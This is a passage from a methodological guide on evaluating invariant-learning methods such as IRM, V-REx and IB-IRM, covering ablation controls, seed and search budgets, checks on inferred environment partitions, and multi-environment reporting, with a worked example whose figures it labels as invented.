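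On the cancer task, V-REx had an average cross-entropy of 0.90, compared with 1.69 for ERM, although its accuracy was slightly lower. Predicting 50% for every example would give 0.69, which is better than both. The loss fell mostly because V-REx was less confident in its wrong answers, so anyone who selects models by loss could mistake smaller outputs for invariance.

More varied training data can improve accuracy more than the penalty does. In a simulation by Slavutsky and colleagues, increasing the number of training environments from 6 to 36 raised accuracy from 57.7% to 93.1% for ERM, from 57.3% to 92.6% for IRM and from 57.2% to 93.1% for V-REx. The amount of data also rose sixfold, which may account for part of the increase.

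### Controls that explain a gain

When a model trained on inferred environments beats ERM, the invariance penalty is only one possible reason. The runs below test the others.

| Control | What it rules out if the full method does clearly better |
|---|---|
| ERM | Ordinary training with good settings would have done as well |
| The same learner on a random partition | The penalty helps as a general regulariser, whatever the groups |
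| Inferred environments with the invariance penalty at zero | The gain comes from giving the smaller environment more weight |
| The class label as environment | The gain comes from balancing the classes |
| IB-ERM, for IB-IRM | The gain comes from compression |

The random groups should have the same sizes as the inferred environments. If the code weights environments equally, each image in the smaller random group gets more weight, and the control should include the noise this adds. Each seed should also use a new random partition, because a single partition can favour shape by chance.

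For IB-IRM, the zero-penalty run should keep the bottleneck term, so that comparing it with ordinary IB-ERM separates reweighting from compression.

When true environments are available, training the same learner on them helps to find the cause of a failure. If the result is good with true environments and poor with inferred ones, the problem is in the inference. If both results are poor, the problem may be in the learner, its settings or the environments themselves.

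#### Equal searches and enough seeds

Every method needs the same number of settings and seeds, and those with a penalty need the same weight grid. ERM has no penalty weight, so its share of the search can go to learning rate, weight decay and stopping time. If two methods are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, a method that keeps the best of 20 runs will appear about 1.4 points better than one that keeps the best of five. That difference is larger than the largest average gain over ERM in DomainBed.

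Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, penalised the variance of risk between environments, as V-REx does, when predicting how long aircraft engines will last. With one seed per weight, the error was 111.48 at a weight of zero, 107.60 at 1, and between 108.82 and 108.99 at 0.5, 2 and 10. They describe this as a U-shaped curve with its minimum at 1. But when they repeated the run at 1 with five seeds, the average error was 108.74, about the same as the single-seed errors at 0.5, 2 and 10. The minimum at 1 was therefore probably due to chance, though the penalty may still help.

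Varying only the seed does not show how much a result depends on the hyperparameter search. *Bringing Equity to Classification* (2023) repeats the entire search and model selection three times and computes its error bars from those repetitions. This takes a lot of compute, but the error bars then reflect the chance that another search would have chosen a different setting.

Training settings carried over from earlier work can also distort a comparison. Most earlier experiments computed each gradient on all 50,000 Colored MNIST images. When Zhang and colleagues used batches of about 1,000, all seven IRM variants improved, and the gap between the best and worst fell from 2.5 points to 1.1.

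### Checking the partition

Some faults in a partition can be found before any invariant training, first by counting the examples of each class in each environment. Class shares near 0% and 100% mean that the partition has reproduced the classes. Similar class shares across environments do not guarantee a good partition, because one environment may still be too small. For example, a perfect split of Waterbirds by background agreement would give 23% waterbirds in both environments, but the smaller one would have few enough examples for a model to memorise.

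To check stability, one can repeat the reference training and the inference with several seeds and compare the resulting partitions. Environment numbers are arbitrary, so they have to be matched first. Chance agreement also needs subtracting. Two unrelated partitions that each put 15% of the examples in the smaller environment agree on 74.5% of examples. Observed agreement of 90% then corresponds to

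$$\frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

on a scale where chance is 0 and identical partitions score 1. A low value means that the partition depends heavily on the random start. A high value doesn't make the partition right, since a split by class is perfectly stable.

The remaining check is to look at examples. Creager and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds subgroups in each inferred environment and suggested that environment inference could help people find the subgroups on which a model does badly. Without subgroup labels, one can draw 50 examples of each class from each environment, shuffle them and have them described by someone who doesn't know which environment each came from. The descriptions should be compared within a class, because otherwise any difference in class shares between environments will look like a difference in background. The same sample gives a rough estimate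 of the label error rate, since finding no errors in 50 examples is still compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

#### Must the inputs predict the environment?

Cao and colleagues propose checking that the inputs carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This test suits their setting because they assume that only the inputs drift while the relation between inputs and label stays the same, and they usually build environments by clustering the inputs. If the inputs then carry no information about the environment, the clusters are no better than random groups.

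In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the two training environments contain the same mix of digits and, if the labels are balanced, equal numbers of red and green images. The images differ only in how often shape and colour indicate the same label, which is 65% of the time in A and 70% in B. The inputs therefore carry only about 0.0014 nats of information about the environment, a thirty-fifth of the threshold, so the test would reject these environments even though IRM first succeeded with them.

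A split by colour agreement would pass the check. Colour is right 94% of the time when shape and colour point to the same label and 65% of the time when they don't, so an image without its label still carries 0.068 nats of information about its inferred environment. MCOLOR has the same pooled proportions and so the same value, but there the split leads IRM to the wrong feature. A split by brightness could score up to 0.69 nats and still be useless if colour were equally reliable in bright and dark images.

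More data would not fix such a split. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies a model in which the label shifts the average of the spurious features. It proves that if this shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives a more suitable test, which checks whether the environment helps predict the label once a chosen set of features is known. Two classifiers receive these features, one with the true environment labels and the other with a shuffled copy of them. The test compares the classifiers' AUCs, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with label 1 above a random example with label 0.

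| Features known | AUC with shuffled environments | AUC with environments A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| Shape | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These are the values expected on Colored MNIST with unlimited data. They show that the relationship between colour and label differs between A and B, while the relationship between shape and label stays the same. A companion test checks the reverse, whether the label helps to predict the environment. Among images whose colour agrees with the label, 53% come from B, compared with 33% of the other images.

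EIIL's environments need more care because EIIL uses the labels to build them. Colour and colour agreement together determine the label exactly, so the AUC for colour is always 1. A more informative test uses the final model's features on held-out data sorted by the same rule. If the environment still helps to predict the label, either the model relies on an unstable feature or the partition has made a stable one look unstable.

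### More than one test environment

Zhang and colleagues tested models in 19 Colored MNIST environments instead of the usual one, with colour misleading on 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of images. IRM Games, which gives each training environment its own classifier, did better than IRMv1 in the standard test environment, but IRMv1 did better when colour was misleading on fewer than 40% of images.

They summarise each method by its average accuracy and by the gap between its best and worst environment.

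| Method, trained on all images at once | Average accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2 | 90.7 |
| IRM Games | 65.7 | 8.8 |
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.4 | 0.3 |

The gap also shows when a model has learned the opposite of colour. Such a model scores 90% in the standard test environment, as the LFF model did, but its average over the 19 environments is about 50% and its gap is about 90 points.

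On this dataset, two numbers contain nearly all the information in the 19. They are the $h$ and $k$ of the census experiment, here a model's accuracy when colour agrees with the label and when it misleads. If colour misleads on a share $t$ of the images, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-t)\,h + t\,k$$

This is a straight line in $t$, so the ranking of two models can change at most once as $t$ varies. The average over the 19 environments is $(h+k)/2$, and the gap is $0.9\,|h-k|$, so reporting $h$ and $k$ is enough when there is one known binary cue.

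Real environments differ in many ways at once, so a pair of numbers cannot represent them. In their simulation, Slavutsky and colleagues used 12 new environments for validation and 50 others for testing. All came from the same population as the training environments, so the results show performance in typical new environments but give little evidence about what happens when a cue is reversed. Reporting the result for the worst environment along with the average partly addresses that risk, if each environment has enough test examples.

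### A worked reporting table

The figures in this example are invented. A team trains IB-IRM to tell deer from foxes in 20,000 camera-trap photographs. The background is typical for the species in 90% of them. The team annotates the background in 800 further photographs, half typical and half atypical, and uses 400 for selection and 400 for the final test. Every run uses the same number of settings and five seeds, and the standard deviations are over seeds.

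| Run | Ordinary held-out accuracy (%) | Typical background (%) | Atypical background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.6 | 96 | 52 ± 3 |
| IB-ERM | 91.3 | 95 | 58 ± 3 |
| IB-IRM, random partition | 91.2 | 95 | 57 ± 4 |
| IB-IRM, class label as environment | 90.4 | 94 | 58 ± 3 |
| Inferred environments, invariance penalty at zero | 88.2 | 90 | 72 ± 3 |
| IB-IRM, inferred environments | 86.7 | 88 | 75 ± 3 |
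| IB-IRM, camera sites as true environments | 88.8 | 90 | 78 ± 3 |

| Check on the inferred partition | Result |
|---|---|
| Images in each environment | 18,100 and 1,900 |
| Share of foxes | 46% and 44% |
| Agreement between seeds, corrected for chance | 0.8 |
| Wrong labels among 100 inspected images from the smaller environment | 6 |

On atypical backgrounds, IB-IRM with inferred environments beats ERM by 23 points. Compression accounts for about 6 points and reweighting for 14. The remaining 3 come from the invariance penalty, but the standard error of that difference over five seeds is about 1.9 points, and accuracy on typical backgrounds fell by 2. The team can claim that the inferred environments helped, but it has no clear evidence that the invariance penalty did.

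The team would have kept ERM if it had selected by ordinary held-out accuracy. The 400 selection photographs have background labels, so the team could also use them to retrain the last layer of the ERM model. This alternative takes little compute and should have its own row.
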